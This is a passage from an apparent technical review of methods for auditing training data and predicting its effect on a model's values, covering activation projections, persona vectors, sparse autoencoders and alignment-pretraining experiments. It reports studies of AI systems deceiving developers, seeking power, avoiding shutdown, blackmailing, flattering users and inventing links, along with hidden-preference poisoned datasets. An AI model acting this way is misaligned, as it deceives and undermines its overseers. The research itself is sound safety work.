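The most reliable remedy is to have people label a sample from the audited dataset without seeing the judge's labels. Ceron and colleagues did this for the policy stances, using 200 training documents and two annotators. The judge's macro-F1 ranged from 0.83 on migration to 0.53 on law and order, and these scores are a good guide to which of the eight stances to trust. They didn't do the same for the left-right labels, so the error rates of those labels on web text are unknown.

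Stratified sampling suits this job, with the documents that the judge called left, right and neutral as the three groups. Suppose an auditor of Dolma finds that 60% of the documents marked left really are left-leaning, along with 2% of those marked right and 1% of those marked neutral. The true prevalence is then

0.042 × 60% + 0.015 × 2% + 0.943 × 1% ≈ 3.5%

This calculation needs no error rates from news articles or any other source.

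The neutral group should get the most labels because it makes up 94% of the dataset. If 3% of it were left-leaning instead of 1%, the estimate would rise from 3.5% to 5.4%. With 500 labels in each group, the standard error is about 0.43 percentage points, only slightly better than the 0.47 from 1,500 documents drawn at random. With 1,200 labels in the neutral group, 200 in the left and 100 in the right, it falls to about 0.31.

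The auditor needs annotators to label a new sample for each substantially different kind of dataset. Error rates measured on web pages may be as wrong for chatbot answers as those measured on news were for web pages. The annotators should include people of different political leanings, because otherwise the correction will only replace the judge's bias with theirs.

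## Predicting what a dataset will teach a particular model

Accurate labels aren't enough to predict what a model will learn from a dataset, because that also depends on what the model would have written without the training. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 1,000 answers that politely decline to say whether the council was right to close the Mill Street shelter. A judge would label them all as neutral. A model that already declines such questions would learn almost nothing from them, while one that usually defends the people who need the shelter would learn to stop doing so.

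Labels can also miss the property that affects what a model learns. Code with hidden flaws contains no moral statements, yet training on it can make a model behave badly in conversations about other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Newer methods therefore run the data through the model before training to estimate how the data would change its behavior. These methods need a model that can already answer questions, so they suit post-training much better than pretraining, which starts from random weights.

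### Comparing the data with the model's own answers

Several of these methods use versions of the same calculation. As a model reads a question x and an answer y, each of its layers produces activations for every token. Averaging one layer's activations over the answer gives a single list of numbers, a(x, y). The auditor then takes four steps:

1. For each SFT example, subtract the activation of the model's own answer from that of the dataset's answer. For each preference pair, subtract the activation of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one.
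2. Average these differences over the dataset. Call the result d.
3. For each value, find a direction v, of length 1, that runs from answers lacking the value to answers expressing it.
4. Calculate the projection v · d. A positive result predicts that training will strengthen the value, and a negative one that it will weaken it.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the direction for concern for the poor is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for personal responsibility is (0.8, −0.6). An SFT dataset contains two questions about the shelter:

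| | Dataset's answer | Model's own answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 3) | (1, −2) |
| Question 2 | (2, 4) | (4, 4) | (−2, 0) |

The average difference is (−0.5, −1). The projections are

concern for the poor: 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.1

personal responsibility: 0.8 × (−0.5) − 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2

The prediction is that the model will show less concern for the poor and put slightly more weight on responsibility.

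For a preference pair with a chosen answer at (3, 2) and a rejected one at (1, 1), the difference is (2, 1), and its projection on concern for the poor is 2.0. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to use this difference. The two answers usually share many tokens, especially near the beginning, and the effects of those tokens on the model's parameters cancel. In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries in a typical DPO update were close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% for SFT.

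### Persona vectors

The calculation's accuracy depends on the directions it uses. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a way to find these directions, which they called persona vectors. They instructed a model to show a trait, such as flattering the user, and then to avoid it. They subtracted the average activation of the second set of answers from that of the first. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies the method to 17 checkpoints from Olmo 3's pretraining, combining 20 prompts with five wordings of the instruction to get 100 answers per trait. An auditor could use the same method to find a direction for approval of shaming poor people.

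To check whether a direction represents a trait, researchers add it to the model's activations while the model answers new questions, a technique called steering. If the trait doesn't become more common in the answers, the direction is probably wrong. But a direction can pass this test and still represent more than the intended trait. When Bhalla and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the classifiers responded to elaborate formatting in general. A direction for compassion might respond to any warm tone. An auditor can test for this with answers that are cold in tone but generous in substance.

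Runjin Chen and colleagues used projections to predict how strongly a model would show a trait after fine-tuning on different datasets. To do this, they had to train the same model on datasets whose effects they could measure. An auditor who has only a new dataset and an untested model can calculate a projection of, say, 1.1 but can't tell whether that is high.

Projections can also score individual examples. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* ranks preference pairs by similar scores and removes or reverses the top 30,000 before retraining.

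### Adding the data to the model's activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict a model's behaviour without finding a direction for it. They call the task Data2Behavior. They averaged the last-token activations across all training examples, scaled the average, and added it to the untrained model's activations while it answered test questions. Their prediction was the share of answers that showed the behaviour.

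They tested this on datasets that gave models a preference for an animal, place or politician, although human and automated screening had removed any visible connection with it. A keyword search and GPT-4o both predicted no effect. The results for Qwen3-14B, an open model, were mixed:

| Preference for | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
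| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right in three of the four cases but greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan. Fine-tuning the same model on ordinary data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the fall probably came from fine-tuning in general and had little to do with the content of the biased dataset. Adding an average activation to a model that hasn't been fine-tuned can't reproduce such an effect.

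The scaling factor is another problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the prediction. An auditor who doesn't know the outcome may be unable to do this. In one of their safety tests, the sign of the factor hardly mattered. Before training, the model gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of attacks. At a strength of 2, adding the data's average activation raised this to 47.25%, and subtracting it raised it to 48%. Training on the data raised it only to 41.85%. If adding and subtracting the activation both make a model less safe, the increase in unsafe answers is poor evidence about what the data would teach.

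The prediction for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds on one processor, while fine-tuning took between 1,708 and 2,519 seconds. For a dataset this small, an auditor could train the model and test it in about 40 minutes. The time saved would matter more for a large dataset, since four examples were enough to predict the direction of the change for Reagan. But every example in that dataset carried the same bias, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder.

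### Finding differences that nobody listed

Persona vectors and Data2Behavior work only for behaviours that the auditor has thought of. A sparse autoencoder can suggest others. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild a list of numbers, x, from a few directions that it has also learned:

x ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_M f_M

Here b is a constant, each f is a direction called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in x. Training forces most strengths to be zero, so each feature has to capture something that recurs in the data. People can often tell what a feature captures by reading the texts where it is strongest.

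In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each preference pair. They used 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair. For each feature, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strong and described how the two answers differed. Another model applied the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers dropped features whose descriptions didn't fit. They then estimated how much each remaining feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

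*What's In My Human Feedback?* distinguishes between the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the answers being compared differ, and those its annotators express. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment used a single model to write four answers that were supposed to reflect diverse values, and these differ more in content. How developers generate the answers therefore limits which values the data can teach, and an auditor can check for these limits before anyone pays for annotation.

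The annotators' choices also conflict between datasets. In hh-rlhf, the dataset that *Value Imprint* examined, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers an answer's chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points. In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowers that chance by 31 points. Movva and colleagues found that many of those refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets gives the model contradictory lessons about refusal.

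Predicting annotators' choices from the features tests how much the features leave out. These predictions had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a language model fine-tuned for the same task. On average, the features captured 67% of that model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. Some annotators also explained their choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, the explanation matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% when it was checked against the same number of inactive features.

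These results describe the data well, but they don't establish what a model will learn from it. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The likely reason is that the topic was irrelevant to the questions. A model might learn to leave sustainability out when it's irrelevant, or to avoid the subject altogether. The data fit both lessons, and the method can't show which one a particular model would learn because it uses the same embeddings whichever model the developer plans to train.

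A short list of named features can also leave out a lot. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model give reasons for choosing each of two options and condense them into a list of named dimensions. Ten dimensions captured roughly 14% to 17% of the variation in the embeddings for moral dilemmas, and 15 captured only 6% for chatbot answers. Much of the rest may be topic and wording, but an auditor can't rule out that some of it concerns values.

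### Using the model's own features

In work from the interpretability company Goodfire, Bhalla and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model they planned to train, so the autoencoder describes the data in terms of concepts that model already uses. Their main test used Llama-3.1-8B after SFT and Dolci, the preference data used to train Olmo 3. Because an autoencoder can split one concept into many narrow features, they grouped features that tend to appear together.

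They analysed the data in two ways. In the first, they started from a concept in the answers, collected pairs whose answers involve similar concepts, regardless of which answer was chosen, and measured how much more often the concept appears in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. They then subtracted the same figure for the rest of the dataset, because otherwise a concept might look rewarded just because chosen answers are longer. In the second, they started from a type of prompt, such as questions about speculative physics, and looked for concepts that appear more often in the chosen answers to those prompts than in the rejected ones.

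To test the predictions, they trained the model with DPO, sampled answers before and after, and measured how much each group of features had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9) when the analysis started from concepts, and 58% (R² = 0.58) when it started from prompts. The lower figure is not surprising, since a type of prompt often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

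The test that produced the impressive R² of 0.9 was fairly easy. The prompts came from Dolci, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on questions unlike the training data. The same autoencoder also measured both the prediction and the outcome. If it fails to distinguish compassion from politeness, the same error will affect both measurements, and they will still agree. R² also measures only how well the predictions and outcomes correlate, so it doesn't show that a predicted change of a certain size in the data produces a change of that size in behaviour.

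Goodfire's announcement of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, cites the 0.9 but omits the 0.58. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it has built the method into Silico, a platform it sells to developers. The method directly measures how the answers differ inside the model before training, but what the model will learn from them is still a prediction. The announcement nonetheless argues that a language model reading a dataset has to guess what another model will learn, while Goodfire can "measure it directly".

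The unexpected behaviours it found are better evidence that the method is useful. After training on Dolci, the model praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although general tests of flattery showed little change. It offered more web links in answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links that the researchers checked were invented. It also became more willing to write a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which nobody would have written a test for. However, these are among the most striking cases, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how often such a warning is false.

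According to Ai2 (2026), the institute behind Olmo, the researchers' test relied on its published checkpoints and training recipes as well as the preference pairs.

### Predicting changes in 265 values

Another, broader 2026 study tried to predict how training would change a model's ranking of 265 values. The researchers used 43,960 requests, each involving an unstated choice between two of the values. For each request, Claude 4 Opus had written sample answers ranging from strongly opposed to each value (0) to strongly in favour of it (6). A language-model judge compared the tested model's answer with these samples and scored it on both values. The value with the higher score won that comparison.

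The researchers turned the results into one score per value with a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. If two values have scores s₁ and s₂, the first beats the second with probability

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

One study tracked the values of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model from the base model through two rounds of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The values changed most during the second round of SFT and during DPO. They changed little during reinforcement learning, perhaps because those tasks rewarded only answers that a program could check. SFT made the model more cautious and DPO made it less so, which agrees with what Bhalla and colleagues found for Dolci.

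To predict such changes, the researchers compared three ways of representing each training example: the activation difference described above, the equivalent difference between text embeddings, and the gradient, which shows how the activations would have to change for the model to fit the example better. They projected each dataset's average onto a direction for each of the 265 values, ranked the results, and compared the ranking with the actual changes. Besides Olmo, they tested models trained on narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and buggy code.

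Most of the predictions were better than chance. Activations worked better for preference data, and embeddings worked better for SFT. The buggy code was an exception. Training on it weakened some of Olmo's safety-related values. The embeddings reflected only ordinary programming questions and failed to predict this, but the activations gave a moderately accurate ranking. This is the study's best evidence that a model's internal response to data can contain information missing from the text's apparent meaning.

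Using 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, which suggests that the relevant signal was spread throughout the data. Such a small sample would take little compute to analyze, but it would be a poor way to find rare lessons. One per cent of Dolci is about 2,600 pairs, so a type of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the data would contribute only two or three.

The method failed on both of Olmo's SFT rounds and on the part of hh-rlhf meant to make models harmless. In hh-rlhf, the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the calculation predicted a safer model. Training made the model less safe, because even the chosen answers were much less safe than what it would have written. In the earlier example, the chosen answer at (3, 2) scored 2.0 for concern for the poor when compared with the rejected one. If the model's own answer is at (4, 5), subtracting it from the chosen answer gives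 (−1, −3), and the projection is −3.0. An auditor of preference data should therefore calculate both projections, and treat a prediction with caution if they have opposite signs.

### How much of the prediction is about refusal

Many of the 265 values in the ranking rise and fall together, and much of the apparent detail in a model's moral profile reflects how readily it refuses requests. In the original test, the sample answers that most strongly favoured certain values were refusals. For instance, a model could show respect for intellectual property by refusing a request. The researchers calculated how often each value's most favourable answers were refusals and compared this with the value rankings of 12 leading models. Claude models tended to rank the values linked to refusal high, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them low.

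This makes the ranking easier to predict. Suppose that training makes a model refuse more, so that half of the values rise and the other half fall. A method that predicted only this shift, putting every value in the correct half but ordering each half at random, would have a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the actual changes. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.

The researchers tried to remove this effect by writing new requests and sample answers that didn't involve refusals. Changes in the values still correlated with refusal, though less strongly. They also found two broad patterns in how the models represented values, one separating cautious values from incautious ones and the other separating emotion from logic. Three datasets of bad advice, on finance, medicine and sport, pointed in nearly the same direction.

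The activation method sometimes did better than refusal alone could explain. It also predicted whether refusal would increase or decrease, which can't be predicted from the link between values and refusal alone. But the researchers call their results on how far training data can predict value changes "somewhat inconclusive", and suspect that their approximations are too simple. The study is reasonable evidence that an auditor can predict whether a preference dataset will make a model more or less cautious, but much weaker evidence that an auditor can predict a change in a value such as loyalty separately from caution.

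### Why the size of a change is harder to predict

The researchers ranked the changes because the projections mean little by themselves. A direction for any value probably contains something generic, such as the difference between a full answer and a vague one. If every value's direction is the sum of a shared part c and a part u specific to that value, then

projection = d · c + d · u

A dataset of full, confident answers may give a large d · c for every value, so all 265 seem bound to rise. This doesn't affect the ranking, because the term is the same for every value. But a ranking always puts some value first, even if training barely changes the model.

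The average difference also leaves out how easily a model learns a lesson. In one experiment, the researchers trained Olmo on 16,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The average difference is equal and opposite for the two versions, but the swapped version, which encouraged refusal, changed the model's values more and in a more predictable way. SFT had already made the model cautious, and making it more cautious was easier than making it less so. The effect can also be far out of proportion to the amount of data. Bhalla and colleagues altered the answers to 5% of the prompts in both SFT and DPO to mention goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions.

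Training settings matter as well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and tested them on others. Across different learning rates, training lengths and dataset sizes, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

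Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. If a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions after training, the formula predicts unsafe answers to 50% of home-repair questions. If shorter training leaves the medical rate at 50%, the formula predicts 31% for home repairs. The size of a dataset's effect therefore depends on training settings that can't be determined from the data.

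Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line on each model in turn, after fitting it to the others. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe answers. Changing which layers they trained also changed the slope for unsafe answers, and training only the last few layers usually made the behaviour spread less. The formula is useful for estimating how far a behaviour will spread, but it requires the behaviour's rate in the training subject, which nobody knows until after some training.

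An auditor can ask only whether a particular failure will occur, without predicting its size. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, 2026), an AI reads a dataset before a model is trained on it and estimates the probability of each of 16 failures. The benchmark contains more than 5,000 questions about 17 models and 32 datasets. The forecasts were well above chance and beat a simple forecaster that knew how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data, but they weren't yet reliable enough to use for deciding which data to keep.

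If the size of the change matters, the best option is a trial run. For example, if a projection suggests that a preference dataset will make a model moralise more, the auditor can train a copy of the model on a few thousand pairs, with the settings planned for the full run, and count its moralising answers before and after training. Repeating this with an ordinary dataset of the same size would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning in general. That comparison would have explained the New York result.

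## Whether changing pretraining data changes a model's values

A trial run is harder to do with pretraining data because the developer has to train a new model for each version of the data. A few researchers have done this, and their experiments give better evidence of causation than the correlation Ceron and colleagues found.

Two early experiments date from 2023. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved a little towards the leaning of the new text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues marked pretraining text according to scores that stood for human preferences, so that the model could learn to tell preferred text from the rest.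 *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method led to less toxic output than fine-tuning did in models with about 100 million parameters.

### Text about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific idea on much larger models. The web is full of stories and arguments about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model told that it is an AI assistant may act as its training text suggests an AI would. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In their tests, misaligned actions include deceiving developers, gathering power and avoiding shutdown.

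The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first model's data were unfiltered. For the second, a blocklist removed nearly all discussion of AI. The third used the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly, and the fourth used the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents in which they behave well. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

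The blocklist flagged any document that mentioned a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "RLHF". It also flagged documents that combined a word like "robot" with a negative one like "dangerous". Tice and colleagues wanted it to catch all 230 examples of hostile machines in a set they had labelled by hand, while removing less than a tenth of the data. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and they replaced the flagged documents with others from the same source. Because the filter was so broad, it also removed harmless text, including a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University.

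The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 test questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written from articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an AI two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the current AI's goals. For each question, several language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI chooses well and about as many in which it chooses badly. The documents included news reports, research papers and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the other action.

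The researchers then asked the trained models the same questions, along with 1,503 more that Claude had based on a textbook. Nobody had written documents for the textbook questions. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, combining four wordings with both orders of the two options. The table shows the share of misaligned choices.

| Pretraining data | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training |
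|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

In the base models, all three changes moved the answers to the article questions in the expected direction. But the good examples cut misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, while a similar number of bad examples raised them by only 6 points and made no difference on the textbook questions. The rate of misaligned choices could have gone higher, because adding bad examples only during midtraining raised it to 67%.

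### The reversal after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with SFT and preference data from Olmo 3. The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with aligned examples still did better than the unfiltered model, at 9% compared with 34%.

The model trained on misaligned examples was the worst of the four as a base model but the second best as a finished assistant. The assistant made misaligned choices 21% of the time, less often than the model trained on almost no text about AI. An auditor who had warned against those documents would have correctly predicted their effect on the base model but not on the assistant.

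Misaligned documents had the opposite effect on the finished model when they appeared only in midtraining. After post-training, that model still made misaligned choices 42% of the time, more often than the unfiltered model. The cause could be when the model was trained on the documents, or how many there were, since the midtraining version used only about a tenth as much synthetic text.

Aligned documents worked at every stage. When they were added only in midtraining, the model made misaligned choices 6% of the time before post-training and 14% after it. Adding them in a final 1 billion tokens of training gave rates of 1% and 9%. This is useful for developers, who can change midtraining data without repeating pretraining. *Announcing Geodesic Research* says the group that ran the experiment is giving up full pretraining runs because midtraining "can do the job" and works with larger existing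 models.

With the added documents, the average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49% for the unfiltered model to 45% for the model with aligned examples throughout, and to 47% when they came later. With aligned examples throughout, scores on two tests of reasoning, ARC Easy and PIQA, fell even more, by 11 points each. Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each version of the data, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

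### How much the forced choices can support

The textbook questions rule out the possibility that the model had merely memorised the right answers to 2,671 scenarios. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, using the same two-option format and similar ideas about what a dangerous AI would do. The model being tested could therefore have learned to choose the cooperative option in such questions without becoming more cooperative in its work.

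The format also distorts the rates a little. If a model tends to pick the first option, averaging over both orders moves its score towards 50%. The unfiltered model had this tendency most strongly, so its 45% is probably a slight overestimate, but the bias was too small to explain the 36-point difference.

The documents were about AI systems, and they seem to have had only a limited effect on the model's wider character. Tice and colleagues gave the base models a personality test. Aligned examples lowered the scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but barely changed those for the five standard personality traits, such as agreeableness. Post-training then removed most of the differences. A model that has learned from such documents that an AI shouldn't deceive its developers may still have learned nothing about whether it is wrong to photograph people queuing for a shelter.

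### Larger models and more realistic tests

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents and another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, while a third copy skipped this step. They then trained all three to reason, using SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar problems, with no safety training.

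On the original questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In conversation, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved about equally well on all but two tests. The copy trained on aligned documents behaved better when it had an opportunity for blackmail, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test about concern for human well-being. In tests where the model carried out tasks and had chances to cheat, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

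In conversation, models trained on either set of documents did at least as well as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misbehaviour of either kind makes the subject more prominent for the model, so it learns good conduct more easily from later training. This would also explain the reversal that Tice and colleagues found. OpenAI didn't test the explanation directly, and it acknowledges that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few.

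Other large experiments have been more encouraging. Anthropic researchers trained a model on documents about the company's constitution for Claude (*Teaching Claude Why*, cited by Baines, Bostock and colleagues in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, 2026). Its behaviour improved on unfamiliar tasks, and the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. *Announcing Geodesic Research* says that Anthropic gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the work. Young describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on documents saying that AI systems misbehave in one mode, marked by a new token, and behave well otherwise. This training made misalignment spread selectively.

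Baines and colleagues' own experiments help explain why results vary so much. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages, and trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about it. In one version, dispatchers follow a charter that shares work fairly, while in the other they choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew gave the same result.

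When the two motives later conflicted, the models mostly followed the documents they had been trained on. The charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples changed to favour the opposite motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

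An audit of the documents, which totaled 190 million tokens, would have predicted what the model said about the charter, but a 2% change in the fine-tuning data determined how it acted. The setting is simple and artificial, and Baines and colleagues trained most versions only once. But real post-training data probably contain some examples that conflict with the values a developer wants, and an auditor of pretraining data may never see them.

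The documents also taught rules less well than fine-tuning examples did. The researchers left two of the charter's seven rules out of those examples. The largest model followed these two rules 53% of the time after reading about the charter and 19% after reading unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. When the researchers removed worked examples of these rules from the documents and left only descriptions, the benefit shrank further.

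### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than removing discussion of AI. A likely reason is that filtering alone left no examples of an AI facing such a choice, while the added documents often described an AI that considered the bad option and rejected it. Doing both reduced misaligned choices to 4% in the base model, compared with 9% for adding examples alone, but after post-training the gap narrowed to 7% against 9%.

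The comparison is biased towards adding good examples, because the researchers wrote them around the test questions, while the blocklist removed neutral text along with the bad. Even so, someone apparently on the team wrote in the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* that they don't expect to recommend filtering, because a model that has read little about AI would understand it less well and so be less useful for AI safety research.

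Maini and colleagues studied harmful text in general, comparing the effects of removing it and of adding text that explains or refuses the harm. They gave web documents a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They also had a language model rewrite unsafe documents to explain the harm. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it was wrong. They used the most harmful documents to produce dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then produced articles drawing moral lessons from those refusals.

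After pretraining, every model learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and was then trained on ordinary mathematics problems. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Successful requests |
|---|---|
| All the original web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 documents and rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6% |
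| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest documents made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues say this is because the model had never seen unsafe text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the strict filter also removed documents with scores of 1 and 2, many of which were presumably only mildly sensitive. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing those documents from the effect of removing unsafe ones.

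The moral lessons came last, so their 5-point contribution may depend on what the model had already learned from the rewritten documents and refusals. The test measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is only a small part of its values. For example, a model can refuse to help with a burglary and still write text that approves of shaming poor people.

The difference between the models depended on when they were tested. Before any safety training, harmful prompts succeeded 44% of the time with the ordinary base model and 11% with the safety-pretrained one. Just after safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so a developer who tested them only then would have concluded that the pretraining data didn't matter. The difference reappeared when the mathematics problems weakened the refusals.

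### Toxic text that made later correction easier

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, to a cleaned web dataset and trained models with about 1 billion parameters on the mix. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, while the amount of clean text stayed the same. They then measured the toxicity of the models' writing on a scale from 0 to 100, using prompts about minority groups.

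| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Without further treatment, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic. After either DPO or steering away from toxicity, it was much less toxic than the model trained on clean text. SFT made far less difference. The benefit of steering peaked when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, then declined. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

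The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions in its activations, so concepts have to share directions. In a very small artificial model, a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the pattern became more common in the data. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on plenty of toxic text can represent toxicity more separately from other concepts, and a developer can suppress it without disturbing much else. Simple classifiers did detect toxicity more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 4chan text than from those of a model trained without it.

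One reason for caution is that the models given 4chan text also trained on more text overall, because the researchers kept the amount of clean text constant. Strong steering reduced the 10% model's toxicity to 2.6, but it also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Toxicity also depends partly on tone, so a polite article arguing that homeless people deserve to be photographed might get a low score. Nobody knows whether training a model on more such articles would make the attitude easier to remove.

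### Varying moral content

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a broad set of values. The researchers wrote a constitution for an assistant and had a language model insert short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. After the shelter comment, for instance, the model might insert an objection that the people in the queue hadn't agreed to appear in anyone's pictures. The inserted comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data.

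The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. In one version the comments appeared throughout pretraining, and in another only near the end. Both models learned from the same tokens, so only the timing differed. Other versions had no comments or excluded harmful documents.

The test of the models' values was a set of dilemmas in which an AI has to put one value before another, such as truthfulness before care. The model with comments throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. Models without comments, or with comments only near the end, ranked learning and creativity highest. Comments throughout also reduced risky choices in the dilemmas by about 18 points compared with ordinary pretraining. Filtering out harmful documents brought no such improvement.

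Tice and colleagues found that late documents worked well, which seems to contradict this result. But their documents described the kind of choice the test would offer, while Minder and colleagues' comments expressed general principles about each document's subject. It may take less training to learn how an AI should act in a familiar type of dilemma than to learn a different order of priorities. Late comments were also enough in Minder and colleagues' experiment for resisting jailbreaks, which is a more specific skill.

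The result also depended on the model's size and post-training. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, risky choices fell by only about 2 points. The improvement on the dilemmas appeared only if the SFT answers expressed the same character as the comments, so an auditor who examined only the pretraining data couldn't have known whether it would appear. Minder and colleagues inferred the models' choices from the probabilities of the two options, because models this small often hedged or refused when they could answer freely.

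*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tried to change a single value, compassion for animals. An 8-billion-parameter chat model trained on roughly 3,000 documents that presented animal welfare as part of good decision-making scored 77% on the paper's test of moral reasoning about animals. A model trained on questions and answers with a similar message scored 40%, but the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so this is weak evidence about which format works better. In a fairer comparison, a model trained on documents about animals scored 56%, and one trained on documents about urban density, produced in the same way, scored 45%.

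Compassion for people also rose, although the documents never mentioned people. This increase persisted through some ordinary fine-tuning, but the advantage on the animal test did not. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples, the two models that had scored 77% and 40% scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The second model improved by 11 points without seeing anything more about animals, which suggests that the test partly measures how well a model answers questions.

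### Which effects an auditor could have predicted

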